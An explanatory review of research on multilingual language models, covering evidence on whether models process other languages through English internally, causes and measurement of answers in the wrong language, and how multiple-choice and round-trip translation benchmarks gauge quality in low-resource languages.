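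Features taken from English worked in a Chinese sentence, which they would not have done if the two languages had separate machinery. The synonym swap took effect only at about four times the features' normal strength, so the features probably capture only part of the process. The researchers also found that English is privileged, since the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents. They describe English as the default output of a multilingual system. In its summary of the work, Anthropic adds that the amount of shared machinery increases with model size.

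*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes similar experiments from 2025, in which copying internal states from one prompt to another could change the language and the concept independently.

Training a model without English can test whether the shared middle layers depend on it. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They trained another model on equal parts of the other four languages. In all the 12-layer models, features in the early and late layers tended to respond to one language, while features in the middle layers responded to several. In the model trained without English, sharing still peaked in layers 5 and 6.

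A shared space in the middle layers therefore doesn't require a dominant language. English still had some influence, since the overlap between other languages' features and English features grew from 77% to 84% as the English share of the training text rose. The models had fewer than 200 million parameters, so these figures may not hold for large models. But the results suggest a way to reconcile the two readings. Training on several languages may produce a shared space, while the mix of training text determines which language that space is closest to.

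### When the training text is less English

If this is right, a model trained on a different mix of languages should lean towards a different language. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared three models of the same size. Japanese made up 0.10% of Llama 2's training text. Swallow is a version of Llama 2 with continued pretraining on text that was 90% Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of Japanese and English.

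When the models wrote Japanese, the logit lens showed English in the middle layers of Llama 2, a mixture of English and Japanese in Swallow, and mainly Japanese in LLM-jp. LLM-jp's middle layers also favoured Japanese when it wrote Chinese, but English when it wrote French. A model can therefore have more than one internal language, depending on its training text and the language it is writing.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found similar evidence when it applied the lens to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Qwen 3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than a later Swallow model and CAT-Thinking, both adapted to Japanese. The paper treats evidence from the lens as only suggestive.

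Aya-23 is a multilingual model in which no single second language stands out. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, tracked 13 languages through its layers during 54 translation tasks. When Aya-23 translated from English to Chinese, Japanese words also gained probability in the middle and later layers. By contrast, Llama 3.1 showed mostly English until the end, and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese showed mostly Chinese. Multilingual training had added other languages to Aya-23's middle layers, but English was still the strongest.

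### Do different instruments agree?

Most of this evidence comes from the logit lens, and recent work shows how much the answer depends on the choice of method. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same internal states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the ordinary logit lens, and the second was the tuned lens, which learns to convert a middle state into the kind of state the last layer would produce. The third finds the language whose typical states are most similar to a given state, without converting that state into words.

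The ordinary lens showed the most English. In Llama 3.1, for example, it showed a lot of English at layers where the comparison of states already favoured the task's language. The tuned lens also favoured the task's language, but it may hide intermediate use of English because it is trained to predict the final output, which is why Wendler and colleagues had avoided it. For Apertus, the ordinary lens and the comparison of states both showed little English.

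Nobody can observe a model's inner language directly, so Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right. Their results show that the claim "the model works in English" is incomplete unless it names the method. Some differences between models still hold across methods. In translation between non-English languages, English words were strong competitors in the middle layers of Llama 2, weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus.

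Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, avoided the problem by changing the model's internal states. They found sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. During the bad translation, they replaced the state of the prompt's last token, at one layer, with the state from the good translation. They then repeated this with a state from a different sentence. Any effect of this second replacement must come from something other than the content of the sentence being translated.

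In Gemma 3, a replacement at around layer 16 switched the output to English, and it made no difference whether the state came from the right sentence. One layer later, content began to transfer too. On reading questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a state from the wrong question, it stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. The choice among closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, came much later. Two other models showed the same order:

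| Model | Total layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice of related language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as an English default that forms before the content does, which may be too strong. In the pairs that produced the switch, the good translation was into English, so the copied state came from a prompt that had asked for English. The experiment most directly shows that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for most other languages. It is weaker evidence that a model asked for Khmer passes through English. The method also changes only one token's state at a time, and all three models are fairly small and not instruction-tuned.

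### Does the English lean cause the faults?

Schut and colleagues write that English-centred processing makes models perform worse in other languages, but their experiments don't test this. A lack of training data in those languages could cause both. A model that has read little Yoruba will probably represent Yoruba text with the help of English, and it will also write poor Yoruba, even if its use of English doesn't affect its writing.

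Zhong and colleagues asked models, in Japanese, in which month the Japanese school year starts. The answer is April, but the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured "nine", for September, when American schools typically start. The last layers corrected this, and the model answered April. "Nine" appeared at only one layer in Swallow and at none in LLM-jp. The example shows why people suspect that working through English internally causes cultural bias in a model's answers. It also shows why this is hard to establish, since an American answer can be present inside the model without reaching the output, and one example can't show how often it does.

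Ozaki, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, tested whether the inner language is related to performance. They expected models to do best when keeping to one inner language, so they tried to disturb it by putting increasing amounts of text about Japanese, Chinese or English-speaking culture before translation exercises and questions about particular countries. They then used the logit lens to measure how steady the inner language was from layer to layer, and measured how often the answer was right.

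If a consistent inner language improved performance, Ozaki and colleagues' measure of instability should have correlated with accuracy at close to −1. On the questions about countries, the correlations ranged from −0.97 to 0.98, depending on the model and the languages. The researchers conclude that a consistent inner language is not always necessary for good performance, because models adjust to the target language near the last layers.

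The test is too weak to settle much. Each of those correlations rests on five data points. For Gemma 3, instability barely changed, and both Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 got at most 2% of the Japanese and Chinese questions about countries right, which leaves almost no variation in accuracy to explain. The test also measured how steady the inner language was, so a model that stayed in English internally would have counted as consistent.

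Some evidence suggests that internal similarity to English helps performance. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that the internal states for high-resource languages were consistently more similar to those for English. Models generally do best in these languages, but they would do worst in them if similarity to English were simply harmful. *Separating Syntax from Language* also cites work in which adding English representations to a model's internal state improved its performance. Similarity to English could still harm style or cultural fit while improving accuracy, and measures of accuracy would miss that harm.

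To find out why their small models failed in Arabic, Chinese and German, Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned them on each language and checked which features changed. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features that produce words of the target language became stronger. The tokenizer also split many Arabic words into fragments, which the first few layers then had to reassemble. Much of the trouble is therefore where text enters and leaves the network, although the researchers also found some weakness in the middle.

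Other possible signs that a model works through English are just as uncertain. Translationese, for example, could come from translated training text instead. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that agents that plan in writing often do so in English, but a written plan is output and doesn't show whether the layers that produced it worked through English.

Bayazit and colleagues leave open whether disagreement between their methods predicts failures in generated text, and their 27 languages include no very low-resource ones. A convincing test, which none of these studies ran, would reduce a model's bias towards English without changing how much text it had seen in the other language, and then count the faults in what it wrote.

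## Why do models answer in the wrong language, and how is this counted?

Google researchers ran into language confusion with mT5, a model they had pretrained on text in 101 languages. In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the model on English questions about short passages, then tested it on passages and questions in other languages. The correct answer was always a phrase copied from the passage. Sometimes mT5 found the right phrase but gave it in English, which Xue and colleagues called accidental translation. For example, "seis años" in a Spanish passage became "six years". More often, the model translated only part of the phrase. In one Russian answer, the word for "chloroplast" began in Latin letters and ended in Cyrillic.

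They attribute this to the fine-tuning examples, in which every answer was in English. As training continues, tokens from other languages become less probable, until the model is most likely to answer any question in English. To prevent this, they continued some of the pretraining task, filling gaps in ordinary text, during fine-tuning. They mixed in one part of this task for every 100 parts of English question answering, with text drawn almost equally from all 101 languages.

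In the two smallest models, this cut the rate of answers that did not appear in the passage by more than 70%. Accidental translation accounted for at least half of those answers. Many of the others were harmless, such as a Russian noun with a different case ending, so the 70% figure doesn't measure accidental translation alone. Xue and colleagues could have forced the model to choose a phrase from the passage, but that would not work for a summary, which has no fixed list of possible answers.

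### Shared meaning and separate words

In *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, Li and Murray (2023) offer a different explanation, based on how fine-tuning changes the model's internal representations. A model that labels the mood of a sentence should give "I am happy" and "Je suis content" the same label, so it helps if the model represents the two sentences identically. A model that generates text has to follow them with different words, but if their representations are identical, it has lost the information about which language to use.

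One study fine-tuned a version of mT5 on English and measured how similar its representations of matching sentences were across languages. Similarity rose during training. In two classification tasks, languages with more similar representations also had better results, with rank correlations of about 0.9. In three generation tasks, they had worse results, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.39. These negative correlations fit the explanation that similar representations harm generation, but they are weak.

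To remedy this, they fine-tuned on two source languages instead of one, with the same total number of examples. This kept the similarity lower, reduced accidental translation by 68% and raised ROUGE-L, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human-written text, by an average of 1.5 points. Two unrelated languages, such as English and Chinese, usually worked better than English and German. However, a second source language also gives the model answers that aren't in English, which is what Xue and colleagues thought was missing. The improvement is therefore consistent with both explanations and doesn't show which is right.

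The result also seems to conflict with Stap's finding that pushing matching sentences closer together improved translation. The results may differ because a translation system usually receives a tag naming the output language, while mT5 has to infer the language from the input.

### The learning rate

Many of the early failures may have a much simpler cause, a learning rate that was too high. The learning rate sets how much training changes the model's internal numbers at each step. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks*, compared six ways of fine-tuning mT5 and a similar model, mBART, to summarise news and answer questions. With a lower learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning on English almost never produced output in the wrong language. Lowering the rate often helped more than the special methods other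 researchers had proposed.

As the rate increased, the models first mixed English words into their answers and then answered entirely in English. Performance in English was usually slightly better at the higher rates, so a developer who chooses the rate by checking only English results could cause the problem without noticing. If the rate is too low, traces of the pretraining exercise, such as placeholder tokens, appear in the output.

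The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. Li and Murray had already used a rate close to the one Chirkova and Nikoulina chose for mT5, though on different data. Using several source languages still improved mT5's summaries after the rate had been tuned and almost every summary was in the right language, so the extra languages must help with more than answering in the right language.

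Newer models can lose a language in the same way. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trained two Llama models to refuse harmful requests. After English-only training, the rate at which the 8-billion-parameter model answered in the right low-resource language fell from 99.7% to 47.3%. Other mixes of training languages left it at about 70%. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed above 99% throughout, so size seems to offer some protection.

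### Off-target translation

Translation systems had shown the same fault earlier, when it was called off-target translation. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained a system to translate between English and ten other languages. They then tested it on the 90 translation directions among those ten, for which it had no examples. On average, 29% of the translations were in the wrong language, and from Turkish to Gujarati the figure was 95%. Of the wrong-language outputs, 77% were in English and 15% repeated the input.

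Scarce data explains only part of this. The rate was highest between two low-resource languages, at 50%, but it was higher between two high-resource languages (27%) than from a high-resource language to a low-resource one (21%).

Chen and colleagues traced the fault to what the first half of the network, which reads the sentence, passes to the second half, which writes the translation. A tag at the start of the input names the output language, but for many languages the first half produced nearly the same result whatever the tag. The second half therefore received little information about which language to write, and it defaulted to English because it had written English far more often than any other language in training.

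Languages that shared many tokens were confused more often, perhaps because a shared token doesn't identify the language being written. Giving each language its own output vocabulary cut the off-target rate from 29% to 5%, but increased the model from 308 million to 515 million parameters. Splitting only the most heavily shared tokens into separate copies for each language added fewer parameters and cut the rate to 8%. Separating the input vocabularies as well raised the rate to 84%. Shared tokens can therefore help a model read a language, as they did with Uyghur, but make it harder for the model to write only in that language.

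Models sometimes fall back on a language other than English. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) fine-tuned models on English text to make them forget chosen information. Afterwards Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave most of its answers in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B was asked medical questions in Hausa, a West African language, it answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language from East Africa.

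### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Researchers needed a common test to compare models that people use as assistants. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages and has two parts:

- The monolingual part has 2,600 prompts. The user writes in one language and expects an answer in it.
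- The cross-lingual part has 4,500 prompts. The user writes in English and asks for an answer in another language, for example by adding "Reply in Turkish".

Each model writes at most 100 tokens per prompt. Software called fastText then identifies the language of every line longer than four words. A second check looks for stray words. It searches for English words from a dictionary in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, but can only search for characters from another script in languages that do.

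Three scores summarise the results:

- The line-level pass rate is the share of all replies that contain no line in the wrong language.
- The word-level pass rate is the share of the replies passing the first check that also contain no stray word.
- The language confusion pass rate is the harmonic mean of the other two, or 2 × *L* × *W* / (*L* + *W*), where *L* is the line-level rate and *W* the word-level rate.

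Suppose a model is asked for 100 replies in Arabic, and 40 of them contain a line in English. The line-level pass rate is 60%. If 6 of the other 60 contain a stray English word, 54 pass the second check, and the word-level pass rate is 54 / 60, or 90%. The harmonic mean of the two rates is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5, or 72%. Only 54 of the 100 replies passed both checks, so the 72% is not the share of replies that were free of errors.

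The harmonic mean keeps a high score on one measure from hiding a very low score on the other. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English, its line-level rate is 1%, but its word-level rate can be 100%, because the single Arabic reply may contain no words from other languages. The ordinary average of these two rates is about 50%, while the harmonic mean is about 2%.

The first results, all for models from 2024 or earlier, varied enormously. The table gives line-level pass rates.

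| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

Llama 3 passed on none of the Korean prompts and only 31% of the German ones, although it could write both languages. On six languages, including Korean, the version without instruction tuning passed 94.7% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version passed 12.1%. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the drop to fine-tuning mostly on English, and tested this on a base version of Cohere's Command R. Fine-tuning it on English instructions lowered its monolingual score from 86.2% to 77.8%, whereas fine-tuning it on a mix with 10% multilingual text raised the score to 98.3%.

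That mix didn't help with cross-lingual prompts, where both versions scored about 78%. In those prompts, a model has to follow an English instruction about which language to use. The wording of the instruction matters too. Command R passed about 85% of the time when the instruction stood on its own, but 69% when it was part of the request, as in "Write an essay in Korean". Complex requests are also harder. GPT-4o passed on more than 97% of the simpler cross-lingual prompts and 82.1% of the complex ones.

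### More recent figures

Leading models now rarely switch to English for a whole reply, at least in well-resourced languages, but stray words and characters are harder to eliminate. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, asked commercial and open models to translate into languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, such as Hebrew and Thai. They counted the outputs that contained at least one character from a script that didn't belong.

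| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese | Stray Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

These figures come from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the table. They can't be compared directly with the benchmark's scores, because they come from a different task and count characters from the wrong script, not lines in the wrong language. A rate of half a percent is low for one reply, but someone who uses a model all day would see such errors regularly.

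The problem may partly return in reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's R1 mixed languages while learning to reason, and that rewarding it for keeping to one language measurably lowered its performance. If training rewards only correct answers, a model can do better by reasoning in whichever language it handles best.

Models answer in the wrong language much more often when the requested language has little text. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) tested whether models kept to the requested language in long pieces of writing, in 141 languages sorted by Joshi and colleagues' resource classes. All the models did well in the high-resource classes. In the lower classes they were much less reliable and differed more from one another, and developers' broad claims of language support did not predict which models would work.

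Ordinary tests don't reveal whether a model tends to answer in the wrong language. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the Language Confusion Benchmark on six small models and compared the results with the models' scores on seven other tasks, including mathematics and topic classification. They found no consistent relationship.

### Where in the network the switch happens

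A reply often starts in the right language and then switches to another. Marchisio and colleagues call the first token in the wrong language the confusion point. They found nine such points in 15 Chinese replies from Command R. The model had an average of 3.6 plausible next tokens at these points, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Switches therefore tend to happen where the next token is least certain, although nine cases are very few.

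Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tested how much that one token affects the language of the rest of the reply. They took replies in which Llama 3 8B had switched language and replaced the token at the confusion point with the one chosen by a version of the same model fine-tuned on many languages. Llama 3 then wrote the rest. This raised its line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%.

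They then used the tuned lens to see what happened just before the switch. English words led in the early and middle layers whether or not the reply was in the right language. Words of the target language overtook them in the last few layers when the reply was correct, but English stayed ahead when it wasn't. Harrasse and colleagues also found much of the problem in the late layers of their small models. English in the middle layers can't by itself explain why a model answers in English, because it also appears there when the model answers in the right language.

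To test the cause directly, Nie and colleagues examined individual neurons, the small units within each layer that add to the model's internal state. They ranked neurons by how much each one raised the probability of the wrong token. For each language, they picked the 100 whose influence had fallen most in the multilingual version and switched them off in the original. The share of lines in the right language rose from 36% to 78%, with little change on two tests of other abilities. Switching off the 100 neurons that most often ranked as important had no effect, so the result depends on which neurons are switched off.

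The experiment is more useful as an explanation than as a fix, because choosing the neurons requires a multilingual version of the model, which could be used instead. Nie and colleagues write that the edited model matches the multilingual version in most languages, but it reached only 50% in Japanese and 40% in Korean, while the multilingual version averaged 98%.

Zhang and colleagues found another cause in the last step, where the model scores each token in its vocabulary. The score is the dot product of the model's state vector *h* and the token's vector *e*, which equals |*h*| × |*e*| × cos θ. A smaller angle θ between the two vectors means the token fits the state better, and |*e*| is the length of the token's vector. A token with a large |*e*| can therefore get a high score without fitting especially well.

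In Qwen3 8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens were among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 4.6% of Latin-script tokens and 0.1% of tokens in all other scripts. This difference gives Chinese words an advantage over Hebrew ones in a Hebrew sentence. It can't explain why a model mixes English and Chinese, since both have many long tokens.

### Correcting single tokens

The simplest way to reduce stray words is to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. For Command R, Marchisio and colleagues found that the word-level pass rate rose from 86.5% at a temperature of 1 to 97.2% at 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Lowering the temperature only works if the most probable token is in the right language. In Qwen3 8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong-language token was the most probable one at 57% of confusion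 points, though a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time.

A suitable word is nearly always available, so Zhang and colleagues added a small network that blocks the unsuitable ones without changing the model itself. At each step, this "gate" reads the model's final state, predicts which scripts are acceptable next, and removes Chinese, Japanese or Latin tokens that don't belong. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, stray Latin text fell from 4.4% of outputs to 0.4%. But the gate distinguishes only broad groups of scripts, so it couldn't stop a Yoruba summary from turning into English, because both languages use the Latin alphabet.

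Another approach is to train the model on the confusion points themselves. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, do this in four steps:

1. The model writes a reply to a training prompt. If the reply has no stray text, the method skips it.
2. If it does, the method goes back to the first wrong-language token and lists the 16 tokens that the model considered most probable there.
3. It extends each candidate by three more tokens, since a single character can take several, and checks whether the result is in an acceptable language.
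4. It changes the model so that the unacceptable candidates become less probable and the acceptable ones more probable.

The size of each change depends on how probable the token already was. For candidate *i*, the training signal is *A*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − μ) / *Z*, where *p*ᵢ is the token's probability, *R*ᵢ is its reward, μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and *Z* scales the signals so their sizes add up to 1. Suppose a model writing Korean gives a Ukrainian word a probability of 0.5 and two Korean words 0.3 and 0.2. The signals are then −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The Korean words gain in proportion to their original probabilities, which helps preserve what the model had learned about which one fits better.

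Choo and colleagues tested the method on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. It raised the share of replies with no stray text from 96.7% to 99.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers raised it to 99.1%, but lowered average accuracy on ten other tests from 58.4% to 50.7%, while the new method lowered it only to 58.1%. The new method's main advantage is therefore that it better preserves accuracy on other tasks. The share of replies with no stray text was already high before training, and none of the four languages is low-resource.

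### What the counts miss

In those tests, Choo and colleagues did not count English as an error, because people who write Korean or Arabic often use English terms and abbreviations. When they did count it, the same untrained models passed 63.3% of the time instead of 96.7%. Their method raised this stricter pass rate to 77.6% but lowered accuracy by about two points. A language confusion score therefore depends heavily on what the researcher allows.

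No automatic rule can make that decision reliably. A Japanese sentence about "AI" is normal Japanese, and a programming answer in Chinese has to contain code in Latin letters. Linguists call the ordinary mixing of languages code-switching. The benchmark tries to allow for code-switching by ignoring capitalised English words and leaving out prompts that ask for code, but this also leaves out many of the situations where mixing occurs. It also doesn't include users who mix languages themselves. *OLA* (2026) studies the case where a user writes in two languages without saying which one the answer should be in, and the model has to infer it from context.

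Language identifiers also need several words to work reliably, which is why the benchmark skips lines of four words or fewer. On question answering, where answers are often only a few words long, Chirkova and Nikoulina found that a well-tuned mT5 appeared to use the right language 92.9% of the time, compared with 99.7% for summaries. They attribute part of the difference to mistakes by the identifier. The 100-token limit also means that a tokenizer that splits text into smaller pieces leaves less text to check, so the model has fewer chances to fail.

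Language identification is least reliable for rare languages, where models probably fail most. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) asked Gemini and GPT-4o Mini to write in Hausa and in Fongbe, a language of Benin. An identifier built for many languages labelled 89% of Gemini's Hausa texts as Hausa, but only 63% of its Fongbe texts as Fongbe. For GPT-4o Mini, the figures were 100% and 53%. The identifier most often labelled the remaining Fongbe texts as English, Yoruba or French. Some of them probably did contain French or English sentences, but we can't tell from the label alone whether a model wrote Yoruba or the identifier mistook Fongbe for it.

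The Language Confusion Benchmark avoids this difficulty by leaving such languages out. Indonesian, one of its less-resourced languages, is in the middle of Joshi and colleagues' scale, and the benchmark includes no African language other than Arabic. Adding Yoruba prompts would be easy, but the word-level check would miss English words in the replies because, for languages in Latin script, it detects only characters from other scripts. For now, human readers are a better choice. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, two people independently identified the language of 128 replies to English and Hausa prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

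## How much worse are the answers, and do the usual benchmarks show it?

A reply in the right language can still be vague, incomplete or wrong. Two results from 2026 give very different impressions of how often that happens. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support*, as of November, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score on a multiple-choice test in Yoruba. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026), models translated English passages into other languages and back. The best open models scored above 88 out of 100 with high-resource languages but below 50 with low-resource ones.

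The two results cover different models and different tasks, so both can be correct. Someone who wants a Yoruba summary needs to know which result better predicts its quality.

### What the multiple-choice scores measure

Anthropic used Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. MMLU is a set of four-option exam-style questions in English. The table gives some of the results, each as a percentage of the same model's English score.

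| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Percentages like these can make a loss look smaller than it is. Suppose Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 both answer 90 of 100 questions correctly in English. In Yoruba, Fable 5.2 would get about 89 right and Haiku 5.5 about 78, so Haiku 5.5 would make about 22 mistakes instead of 10. Guessing also raises scores, so a model that understood no Yoruba would still get about 25 questions right, or 28% of its English score.

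For Fable 5.2, the loss is so small that details of the test matter. Anthropic left out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that the model didn't answer. These made up as much as 1.7% of the questions for a single score, which is more than the 1.5-point gap between Yoruba and English. Anthropic also let the models think for as long as they could, and people who use less thinking may see a larger gap.

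The multiple-choice format is a bigger limitation. Skorobogat and colleagues examined the written reasoning of several models, though not Claude, and found that most reasoned largely in English whatever the language of the question. On one test, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did so at least 92% of the time. A model that works this way can answer a question in Yoruba without writing any Yoruba, since its answer is a single letter. The 98.5% figure is therefore good evidence that Fable 5.2 understands exam questions in Yoruba, but almost no evidence of how well it writes the language.

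### Translating out and back

Skorobogat and colleagues built a benchmark, Lost in Translation, that makes a model write in every language it tests:

1. The model translates an English passage into one language, translates the result into another, and continues until it has gone through four languages.
2. The same model translates the fourth version back into English.
3. An LLM judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the final English text with the original and deducts points for errors.

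The judge compares two English texts, so nobody has to write a correct Quechua translation for comparison, and the test doesn't depend on the judge's ability in Quechua. This matters because LLM judges are least reliable in the languages that most need testing.

The benchmark has 1,600 samples, made by translating 200 texts through eight sequences of languages. A fifth of the texts are academic abstracts and a fifth are informal writing. The rest test things that translation easily loses, such as politeness, implied meaning and who a pronoun refers to. Three sequences use only high-resource languages, for example Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian. Two include low-resource languages, and the other three fall between these groups. The African sequence runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

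The scoring scale comes from professional translation. A perfect text scores 100, and the judge takes off 1 point for a minor error such as slight awkwardness, 5 for a major error that changes the meaning, and 25 for a critical error such as invented content. Translators usually treat 80 as the pass mark, so a text with four major errors can just pass, but a single critical error fails it. A text with many errors can score below zero.

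| Model | Mean score, high-resource | Mean score, low-resource | Passed, high-resource | Passed, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 75.4 | 97.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B (thinking) | 88.9 | 43.7 | 89.5% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.6 | 39.2 | 89.0% | 32.0% |
| GLM-5 (thinking) | 88.5 | 26.5 | 89.8% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 85.4 | −2.9 | 84.0% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.6 | −3.7 | 81.3% | 1.0% |

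Gemini 3 Flash, the only closed model in the study, lost far less than the others. The drop from 88 to below 50 therefore applies to open models of early 2026, and today's leading commercial models may do considerably better.

The long sequences also exaggerate the difference between languages, because each text goes through five translations and errors accumulate. If each translation had a 2% chance of ruining a text, about 90% of texts would survive all five. If the chance were 20%, only 33% would. These survival rates are close to Gemma 4's results of 89% and 32%. A user who needs one translation would run the risk only once.

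The risk is uneven, since a sequence's result depends most on its weakest languages. Gemma 4 passed on 60% of texts in the African sequence and 4% in the South American one. It probably handled Portuguese and Spanish well, so Quechua and Guarani must have caused most of the failures. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences don't show how well a model does in any single language.

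### Do round trips predict what users think?

The main argument for the method is that its scores agree with people's preferences. Skorobogat and colleagues compared three open models' scores on several tests with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The models were Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B, each with and without extended reasoning.

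| Test | What the model does | Rank correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in Translation | translates out and back | 0.94 |
| MT-AIME24 | solves translated competition maths problems | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE | answers multiple-choice questions on regional knowledge | −0.26 |

Six models are very few for such a comparison. The rank correlation for six items is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / 210, where *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. A value of 0.94 means Σ*d*² is 2, so the rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring models. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders would agree at least this closely, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the six models are three pairs of closely related ones. With so few, −0.09 and −0.26 are not distinguishable from zero, and they don't rule out a moderate positive relationship.

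The choice of languages is a bigger limitation, because the user ratings covered only Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, all well resourced. The passages also went through one language at a time for this comparison, not four. The 0.94 is therefore no evidence that the scores for Hausa or Guarani match what speakers of those languages would think. Global-MMLU wasn't part of the comparison either, although INCLUDE has a similar format.

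The claim that the usual benchmarks measure something other than skill in a language has better support. Across the same six models, MT-AIME24 scores correlated with scores on an English maths test (0.94), and INCLUDE scores with those on an English knowledge test (0.83). Extended reasoning raised MT-AIME24 scores by more than 20 points, yet users often rated those versions no higher. Skorobogat and colleagues also examined one Qwen3 model's mistakes. Most of those on MT-AIME24 were reasoning errors made after interpreting the question correctly, and most of those on INCLUDE were factual errors.

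### What the return journey hides

A round trip tests two skills at once. The return translation can garble a good Hausa text, or repair a bad one by guessing what a clumsy sentence meant. A model that left the passage in English would lose no points, so language confusion can pass for perfect translation unless someone checks the text in between. Stilted Hausa doesn't lower the score either, because only meaning counts.

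To address these objections, Skorobogat and colleagues tested the models on 60 more texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and sudden changes of tone. The models ranked in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95. The ranking is therefore stable, but these tests were also round trips, so they can't show whether the method detects bad intermediate translations. The researchers' own reading of the outputs is more reassuring, because the stronger models tended to carry awkward phrasing in an intermediate version through to the English instead of smoothing it over.

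*M-GATE*, a benchmark from the language company RWS, translates the same 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back, one language at a time, which makes its results easier to interpret. Three LLM judges then rate from 1 to 5 how much of the original meaning remains. The scores below cover the harder half of the sentences, are averaged over 53 models in various settings, and are rescaled to 0–1.

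| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.89 |
| German | 0.88 |
| Maltese | about 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.29 |

On the original scale, German averaged 4.5 and Fijian 2.2, which is close to the rating for a text with a substantial part of its meaning missing or wrong. Long sequences alone therefore don't explain the drop for low-resource languages. Scores rose with a language's share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the share), but Maltese did far better than its tiny share would predict. The RWS researchers suggest that this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, so many good translations exist.

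Three professional linguists rated 300 of the round trips, and their average ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.78. They agreed with the judges as closely on low-resource languages as on high-resource ones. However, the linguists saw the same two English texts as the judges, so this check supports the grading but does not measure the quality of the Fijian text.

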